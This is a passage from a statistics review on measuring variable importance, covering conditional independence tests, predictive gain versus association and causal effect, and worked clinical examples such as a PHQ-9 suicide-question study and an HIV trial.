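Testing whether the prediction errors are fully independent would also detect curves, but it can wrongly reject conditional independence given L, as an example from Shah and Peters shows. Let A = L × N1 and Y = L × N2, where L, N1 and N2 are independent standard normal variables. A and Y are independent given L, but both tend to be far from zero when L is, so the sizes of their prediction errors are related. A test for any dependence between the errors would therefore reject, although their covariance is zero, as it should be.

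Because the test uses only the covariance, it misses A when Y = A^2 + noise. Shah and Peters suggest also testing transformations of A and L, such as A^2, and using the largest result. This works only if the analyst includes a suitable transformation, and each one requires another regression. Scheidegger and colleagues instead weight people differently depending on L, so that opposite effects in different groups don't cancel. Lundborg and colleagues point out that this weighting still cannot detect a variable whose covariance with Y is zero at every L, as when Y = A^2 + noise.

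### The projected covariance measure

Lundborg and colleagues use the data to find the right transformation. Their test has four steps:

1. On one half of the data, predict Y from A and L. Regress these predictions on L and subtract the result, which leaves an estimate of mu(A,L) - m(L). If it is negatively related to the outcome, reverse its sign.
2. Divide it by an estimate of the outcome's variance given A and L, so that people with very noisy outcomes count for less. Call the result the person's score.
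3. On the other half, regress Y on L and the score on L, and multiply each person's two residuals.
4. Divide the average product by its standard error, and reject conditional mean independence at the 5% level if the ratio is above 1.645.

For Y = A^2 + noise, the first step produces a score close to A^2 - 1, which covaries strongly with Y. In general, if the score were exactly mu(A,L) - m(L), the average product in the population would be Delta. The test therefore measures the same signal as the split-sample test, but estimates it as one covariance instead of a difference between two large scores.

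If A is irrelevant, the score contains only noise and shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. This doesn't cause the trouble that a zero gain causes for the ordinary interval, and Lundborg and colleagues use a linear model to explain why. In that model, the score is a fitted coefficient multiplied by A, plus a function of L that the third step removes. The fitted coefficient is close to zero, but it multiplies both the average product and its standard error, so it cancels out of their ratio, except for its sign. Since the coefficient comes from the other half of the data, its sign is independent of the rest, and the ratio is still approximately normal.

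By the same argument, theta must be about 0.035 for the test to have 80% power in the linear example with 10,000 people, because the test uses half the sample to determine the sign of the effect and only the other half to test it. For the same power, a direct test of theta needs a theta of 0.03, and the split-sample test needs 0.27.

Lundborg and colleagues also study the smallest gain that any test can detect when mu(A,L) could be any sufficiently smooth function. If mu has s derivatives and A and L together contain d variables, this limit is of order n^(-4s/(4s+d)). A version of their test reaches the limit when s is at least 3d/4, which makes the limit of order n^(-3/4) or smaller. With 14 variables, however, mu would need more than ten derivatives to meet that condition. The version in the proof divides the data into four parts, which they don't recommend in practice because the test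 may then perform worse in small samples.

### How the tests compare in simulations

Lundborg and colleagues compared their test with several others, using 2,500 simulated datasets for each setting. The first simulations had seven covariates, between 250 and 1,000 observations, and additive regressions, which sum a smooth curve for each variable. In one setting, A and Y both followed the same sine curve in one covariate, so they were highly correlated but independent given L. A widely used kernel test and the standard p-value from an additive model rejected far too often. The new test rejected about 5% of the time in the larger samples when it used a single random split. A version that averages the results of six splits, to make the answer depend less on chance, was conservative.

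They then added a multiple of A^2 to the outcome. In the first setting, the covariance between A and Y varied with L but averaged zero. In the second, it was zero at every L. Their test and the split-sample test of Williamson and colleagues had good power in both settings. The weighted generalised covariance measure with estimated weights had power in the first but little in the second, as the theory predicts. The gain in the first setting was 16% of the noise variance, large enough for the split-sample test to have a reasonable chance of detecting it even with 1,000 people.

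A second group of simulations used random forests, more complicated functions, and between 10,000 and 40,000 observations. The noise was larger when A was positive, so A affected the spread of the outcome. When A did not affect the mean, the averaged version of the new test was slightly conservative and the split-sample test very conservative, while all the other methods rejected too often to some degree. When A did affect the mean, only the new test had good power in all the settings. In one setting, the gain was less than 1% of the average noise variance, so small that even with perfect fits and 40,000 observations, the split-sample test would have only about a 10% chance of rejecting.

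Lundborg and colleagues designed several of these settings to defeat tests based on a simple covariance, so the results don't show that their test is best in ordinary data. If the effect is roughly linear, the generalised covariance measure is simpler and slightly more powerful. The new test depends on the algorithm used in the first step. When the outcome depended on an interaction between A and a covariate, and the regressions could only add separate curves, the test had some power only in the larger samples, and only because the estimated variances contained part of the signal. Their general conditions hold for linear regression and splines, but Lundborg and colleagues have not verified these conditions for random forests, which performed well in the simulations.

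The test gives a p-value, which shows neither the direction of the association nor the size of the gain. Lundborg and colleagues describe it as an open problem to construct a confidence interval for the gain that remains valid when the gain is zero or close to zero.

### A lower bound for the gain

Zhang and Janson (2020), in *Floodgate*, solve part of this problem with a method that gives a lower confidence bound for Delta. The idea follows from the equation at the start of this section. Since E(R^2) can't be negative, Delta is at least theta^2 E[Var(A|L)]. The derivation still works if any function h(A,L) takes the place of A, which gives

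Delta >= (E[Cov(Y, h(A,L) | L)])^2 / E[Var(h(A,L) | L)].

The two sides are equal if h is the best prediction, mu(A,L). The analyst can use any algorithm to choose h on one part of the data and then estimate the right side on another, because a poor choice of h lowers the bound but doesn't make it invalid. For Y = A^2 + noise, choosing h = A gives a bound of 0, and h = A^2 gives the full gain of 2. An algorithm that mistakenly learned A^2 + A would give a bound of 4/3.

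Unlike the regression-based tests, the method requires the analyst to know the distribution of A given L. This is realistic when investigators assign A at random, but rarely in a study of blood markers. Zhang and Janson show that it is sometimes enough to know a model for this distribution, for example that the covariates are jointly normal, and they study what happens when the assumed distribution is wrong. The bound is also one-sided. A high value shows that a variable is worth having for prediction, but a value of zero could mean that the variable is useless or that the algorithm missed its contribution.

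## Whether a study needs predictive worth, an association or a causal effect

People who ask how important a variable is may want to know different things. A clinic choosing which tests to pay for needs to know how much each test result improves predictions. An epidemiologist studying an exposure needs to know how the outcome varies with it, and a government planning to reduce that exposure needs to know how the reduction would change the outcome.

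Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, distinguishes three purposes of regression: predicting new cases, estimating regression surfaces, and "attribution", or assigning significance to individual predictors. Efron calls methods such as random forests and neural networks "pure prediction algorithms". Estimating the predictive gain combines prediction and attribution, because it uses these algorithms for a kind of attribution.

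Researchers who measure variable importance mostly share the clinic's question of whether a variable improves prediction enough to justify collecting it. Wolock and colleagues suggest that investigators could prioritize collecting highly important variables and drop those that are too expensive or burdensome for what they add. Researchers who estimate associations have aims closer to the epidemiologist's, and many also hope to learn about causes. One analysis may not serve both groups, because a variable with a strong association often isn't a good predictor.

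### Strong associations that classify poorly

Epidemiologists usually regard an odds ratio of 3 as a strong association. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio in Gauging the Performance*, the working-paper version of a 2004 journal article, show how little it can mean for an individual. Suppose a marker is either positive or negative. Let TPF be the share of people with the disease who test positive, and FPF the share of people without it who do. Then

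odds ratio = [TPF / (1 - TPF)] × [(1 - FPF) / FPF].

A marker with an odds ratio of 3 that is positive in 10% of healthy people finds only 25% of cases, because TPF/(1 - TPF) is 3 × 0.1/0.9, or one third. A marker with the same odds ratio that finds 80% of cases must also mislabel 57% of healthy people. The AUC of a single yes-or-no marker is 0.5 + (TPF - FPF)/2, so the first marker has an AUC of 0.575 and, with no other covariates, a predictive gain of 0.075.

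These figures use the true odds ratio, so a better method of estimating the association would not change them. Markers with much larger odds ratios can also classify people poorly. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* calculates that a genetic marker that detects 80% of cases mislabels about 73% of healthy people if its odds ratio is 1.5, 29% if it is 10, and 7% if it is 50.

Pepe and colleagues also give a real-data example with two blood markers for pancreatic cancer. In a logistic regression that included both CA-19-9, the established marker, and CA-125, the odds ratio for CA-125 was 2.54 (p = 0.002). But at a false positive rate of 5%, CA-19-9 alone detected 68% of cases, and the two markers together detected 71%.

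They call this improvement negligible, but that depends on the costs. The improvement would mean 30 more detected cases per 1,000 patients with the disease, which might justify a cheap test. Still, a clinic could not have learned from the odds ratio or its p-value that the improvement was only three percentage points.

A marker's accuracy can also differ between groups that have the same odds ratio, and an analyst who compares only the odds ratios would miss this. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a marker has an odds ratio of about 507 in both men and women. It detects 97% of cases in men and 94% in women, but 6% of healthy men test positive, compared with 3% of healthy women. A screening programme would therefore send twice as large a share of healthy men as of healthy women for unnecessary follow-up.

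A marker that classifies individuals poorly may still be useful for groups. Pepe and colleagues note that people with a risk factor that triples their risk are a sensible target for prevention or screening, and that recruiting them can often make trials more efficient.

Statistical significance is an even less reliable guide to prediction. Genome-wide association studies look for genetic variants that are more common in people with a disease. *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (2015) observes that researchers have had little success using the significant variants to make predictions for individual patients. It uses simulations and a breast cancer dataset to show that higher significance does not always mean better prediction.

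Sample size is one reason a variable can have a very small p-value and still predict poorly. Suppose 52% of people with a disease carry a variant, compared with 50% of people without it. In a study with 50,000 people in each group, the difference is more than six standard errors from zero, and the p-value is about 3 × 10^(-10). Yet if we guess that carriers have the disease and everyone else doesn't, we will be right only 51% of the time in an equal mix of the two groups. A larger study would make the p-value smaller without improving the guesses.

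The opposite can happen when variables predict well only in combination. Lo's *Prediction and variable selection in political science* recommends searching directly for predictive variables instead of significant ones. Lo's preferred method, partition retention, looks for small groups of interacting variables, and it reduced the prediction error on the breast cancer data from 30% to 8%. Those data contain 4,918 gene measurements but only 97 patients, so both error rates are imprecise. Because there are so many possible groups, it is also essential to keep the patients used to test the predictions out of the search.

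### A question about suicidal thoughts

The ninth question of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that many clinics already use, asks about suicidal thoughts. A patient's answer is known to be associated with later suicide attempts. Williamson, Moodie and colleagues (2023), in *Inference on summaries of a model-agnostic longitudinal variable importance trajectory*, estimated how much the answer improves predictions of these attempts and examined whether the improvement changes over repeated visits.

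The study used health records from two US health systems, covering 184,782 people who sought mental health care between 2009 and 2017. It included each person's first visit and up to five later ones, at least 90 days apart, for a total of 343,950 visits. The outcome was a suicide attempt, fatal or not, in the 90 days after a visit. This happened after about 0.5% of visits.

At each visit number, they estimated the gain in AUC from the ninth question and then averaged the gains. The table shows the Super Learner results.

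| Information already available | Average gain in AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.129 | 0.093 to 0.166 |
| Age, sex and past self-harm | 0.092 | 0.069 to 0.115 |
| Demographics, past self-harm, diagnoses and use of care | 0.018 | 0.000 to 0.036 |
| All the other variables | 0.016 | -0.003 to 0.034 |

The gain over all the other variables had a p-value of 0.047, well above the threshold of 0.0025 corrected for multiple tests. There was no clear trend across visits, but the evidence about later visits is limited because only 4,093 people had all six.

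Williamson and colleagues conclude that clinicians should continue to ask the question at follow-up visits. The results support this for a clinician who knows little more than the patient's age, sex and history of self-harm. They support it less strongly for a health system whose software already predicts risk from detailed records. Even there, the answer may be useful because it can start a conversation about treatment, whether or not it improves prediction.

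The choice of performance measure also matters. If a clinic flags the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk, adding the question to age, sex and past self-harm raises the share of attempts the clinic catches by an estimated 16 percentage points (95% interval 13 to 20). This gain may matter more to a clinic than a gain in AUC, but its estimate is less certain. In simulations with 5,000 people, the Super Learner's intervals for this kind of gain contained the true value only 55% to 68% of the time.

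A coefficient for the ninth question would instead estimate, for example, how much higher the risk is among patients who report frequent suicidal thoughts than among otherwise similar patients who report none. Neither the coefficient nor the gain shows how much treating those thoughts would reduce the risk. Williamson and colleagues say that predictive importance is typically not explicitly causal, but that it can give some understanding of mechanisms and so help in developing interventions. However, a variable may predict an outcome extremely well without affecting it.

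### A good predictor with no effect

Suppose Y equals L plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, and A equals Y plus independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.1. For example, Y could be the amount of damage a disease has done to an organ, and A could be the result of a blood test that detects it.

Among people with the same L, the covariance of A and Y is 1 and the variance of A is 1.1, so theta is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Predictions from L alone have a mean squared error of 1. Adding A reduces the error to about 0.09, so Delta is also about 0.91. Both measures are large, but changing A would not affect Y. Removing the marker from the patient's blood would improve the test result without repairing the organ.

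The same data could come from a process in which A does affect Y. Suppose A equals L plus noise with a variance of 1.1, and Y equals L + 0.91(A - L) plus noise with a variance of 0.09. Apart from rounding, A, Y and L have the same joint distribution as before, but raising A by one unit now raises Y by 0.91. More data or a better algorithm can't distinguish the two processes, because any statistic computed from these three variables has the same distribution under both.

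The distinction may not matter to a doctor who wants to diagnose the damage, and the blood test is excellent for that either way. It matters to someone choosing a treatment. It also matters to someone who wants to predict damage, because a test that responds only to existing damage is uninformative before the damage occurs.

### What a causal reading requires

To interpret either measure causally, an analyst needs assumptions about how the data arose. For an exposure A that is 0 or 1, *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous causal effects* lists the usual three:

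- Consistency: the outcome we observe for an exposed person is the one they would have if we had assigned them to exposure, and likewise for an unexposed person.
- Exchangeability: among people with the same L, exposure is unrelated to the outcomes they would have with and without it.
- Positivity: at every value of L, people have some chance of being exposed and some chance of not being exposed.

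Random assignment guarantees exchangeability. In an observational study, exchangeability requires L to capture the common causes of A and Y, and the data can't confirm that L does. Flexible algorithms can adjust accurately for the covariates in L, but not for a common cause that nobody recorded.

Under these assumptions, the difference D(L) between exposed and unexposed people with the same L is the average effect of exposure among them. Theta, with the identity link, is then a weighted average of these effects. The gain also has a causal interpretation. Since mu(A,L) - m(L) equals (A - p(L)) D(L), where p(L) is the probability of exposure,

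Delta = E[p(L)(1 - p(L)) D(L)^2].

Delta is therefore a weighted average of squared effects, so a government could not tell from it whether to encourage or prevent the exposure. If a policy exposed everyone, the gain would be zero, however large the benefit, and theta could no longer be computed.

L should also differ between the two purposes. For prediction, it should contain whatever will be available when someone makes the prediction. For a causal effect, it should contain the common causes of A and Y, even those a clinic would never record, and should normally exclude the consequences of A.

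### Adjusting for a mediator

A mediator is a variable through which A affects Y. Suppose A is salt intake, the mediator M is blood pressure, and Y is damage to the arteries. On suitable scales, A has variance 1, M equals A plus noise with variance 1, and Y equals M plus 0.5A plus noise. All the variables are normally distributed, the noise terms are independent, and there are no other covariates.

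Raising A by one unit raises Y by 1.5, of which 1 comes through blood pressure, M. If L is empty, theta is 1.5 and Delta is 1.5^2, or 2.25. If L contains M, theta is 0.5. The variance of A among people with the same M is 0.5, so Delta is 0.5^2 × 0.5 = 0.125. Adjusting for blood pressure cuts theta to a third and Delta to an eighteenth.

The small gain is the right answer for a clinic that already measures blood pressure and is deciding whether to ask about salt too. But theta would now be badly misleading for someone planning to reduce salt intake, because eating less salt would also lower blood pressure.

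In this example, the adjusted theta equals the direct effect of salt, meaning the effect that does not pass through blood pressure. The two would differ if blood pressure and artery damage had a common cause that the analyst had not measured. Let U be the severity of kidney disease, with variance 1 and independent of salt intake. Suppose M = A + U and Y = M + U plus noise, so that salt has no direct effect.

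Without adjustment, theta is 1, the correct total effect. But among people with the same blood pressure, those who eat more salt must have milder kidney disease. Substituting U = M - A gives Y = 2M - A plus noise, so the adjusted theta is -1. An analyst who interpreted this as a causal effect would wrongly conclude that salt protects the arteries.

The gain from salt given blood pressure is 0.5, and a clinic can use that figure for prediction without correcting it. Knowing how much salt a patient eats helps explain why their blood pressure is high, which improves the prediction even though salt has no direct effect. Adjusting for a mediator can therefore make a causal estimate wrong while the gain remains a correct measure of predictive worth.

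### Variables that explain who benefits from a treatment

Doctors often want to know which patients benefit most from a treatment. The measure of Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt addresses this by applying the predictive gain to treatment effects instead of outcomes. To define it, let T be a treatment that is 0 or 1, A the covariate whose importance we want, and L the other covariates. Let tau(A,L) be the average effect of T among people with the same A and L, and let tau(L) be the average effect among people with the same L. The importance of A is

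E[(tau(A,L) - tau(L))^2].

Dividing it by the variance of tau(A,L) gives the share of the variation in effects that only A can explain.

Suppose a treatment raises the outcome by 10 in men and by 2 in women, and the two groups are equally common. The average effect is 6, so knowing a patient's sex changes the predicted effect by 4 in either direction, and the importance of sex is 4² = 16. If there are no other covariates, sex explains all the variation in average effects, but not necessarily all the variation in individual effects, since some men may benefit more than others for reasons the data don't include.

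Estimation is harder than for the predictive gain because nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment. Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt use a substitute for each person's effect, called a pseudo-outcome:

1. Fit one function that predicts the outcome from T, A and L, and another that predicts the probability of treatment from A and L.
2. For each person, subtract the predicted outcome without treatment from the predicted outcome with it.
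3. Correct this difference using the person's actual outcome. If everyone has a 50% chance of treatment, add twice the prediction error for a treated person, and subtract twice the prediction error for an untreated person. The result is the pseudo-outcome.
4. Estimate tau(A,L), for example by regressing the pseudo-outcomes on A and L. Then regress the estimated effects on L to estimate tau(L).
5. Compute each person's squared error in predicting the pseudo-outcome from L alone, subtract the squared error using A and L, and average the differences.

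They recommend cross-fitting. The conditions resemble those for the predictive gain, but the product of the errors in the functions from step 1 must also be small enough. This is easier to achieve in a randomised trial because the investigators know the probability of treatment. The usual confidence interval again fails when the true importance is zero.

Their data come from a trial in people with HIV, in which they compared 522 patients assigned to zidovudine and didanosine with 561 assigned to didanosine alone. The outcome was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, after about 20 weeks. On average, the combination raised the count by about 28 cells per cubic millimetre, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 43.

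They then estimated the importance of 12 characteristics measured before treatment. The initial CD4 count and a history of homosexual activity ranked highest in nearly every version of the analysis. But the evidence that effects varied was weak. With cross-fitting, the confidence interval for the variance included zero, and the estimated standard deviation of the effects was about 35 cells, compared with 55 to 60 without it. In their simulations, estimates of importance tended to be too high without cross-fitting and too low with it, so the true values may lie in between.

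They recommend first estimating the average effect and the variation in effects, then turning to individual covariates only if substantial variation remains plausible. This is sensible because a ranking of covariates means little if the effects may not vary.

Correlated covariates cause the same problem as before. In one simulated population, the treatment effect was X1 + 2 X2 + X3, with a variance of 8, and X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.5. X1 explained 4 of this variance on its own but only 0.75 beyond the other covariates, and its Shapley value was 2.375. (The paper prints 3.375, but then the Shapley values would add up to 9 instead of 8.) *Variable importance for causal forests* (2023), which adapts the measure to random forests for treatment effects, likewise notes that a variable strongly correlated with the others has low importance.

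The measure is causal only with respect to the treatment. Random assignment shows that the drugs changed CD4 counts, but not that a patient's initial count caused them to respond better or worse. The initial count could be a sign of how long they had been infected. A covariate can also explain much of the variation without affecting any decision. In the example with men and women, everyone benefits, so a doctor would treat both groups even though sex accounts for all the variation.

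### Choosing a quantity for the question

The table suggests a starting point for five common questions.

| Question | Quantity to estimate | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Should a clinic buy a test? | Predictive gain over what it already measures | The performance measure should reflect the decision, and the gain must justify the cost |
| Which questions can a questionnaire drop? | Joint predictive gain of the questions to drop, given those that remain | Several overlapping questions can each have a gain near zero but matter together |
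| How does an outcome vary with an exposure? | Theta, with the spread of slopes or a curve | One slope can hide opposite associations |
| What would an intervention do? | An average causal effect, plus importance for effect variation if the question is who benefits | An observational study needs strong assumptions |
| Which inputs drive a fitted model? | Extrinsic importance, such as permutation importance or SAGE | The result describes that model, not the best possible one |

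Recent guidance on prediction mostly agrees with the first row. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, says that the importance of individual predictors is usually secondary to the whole model's performance, but may matter when considering a new biomarker for routine use. It suggests fitting the model with and without the predictor and comparing performance. It adds that changing a predictor can help prevent disease only if its association with the outcome is causal.

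*Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research*, a review of published recommendations, similarly warns against choosing variables by statistical significance. This method keeps variables with very small associations in large datasets and can miss useful variables in small ones. It also exaggerates the coefficients of the selected variables, because a coefficient that is too large by chance is more likely to be significant.

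*Developing clinical prediction models* is less consistent with the evidence on odds ratios. It describes regression coefficients as a simple way to assess predictors' importance, and warns that they may be unreliable when predictors overlap. The pancreatic cancer example also shows that even a clearly significant coefficient can go with a very small improvement in detection. The guide offers permutation importance as a more advanced alternative to refitting the model, but refitting is better for a clinic deciding whether to stop collecting a measurement when measurements overlap.
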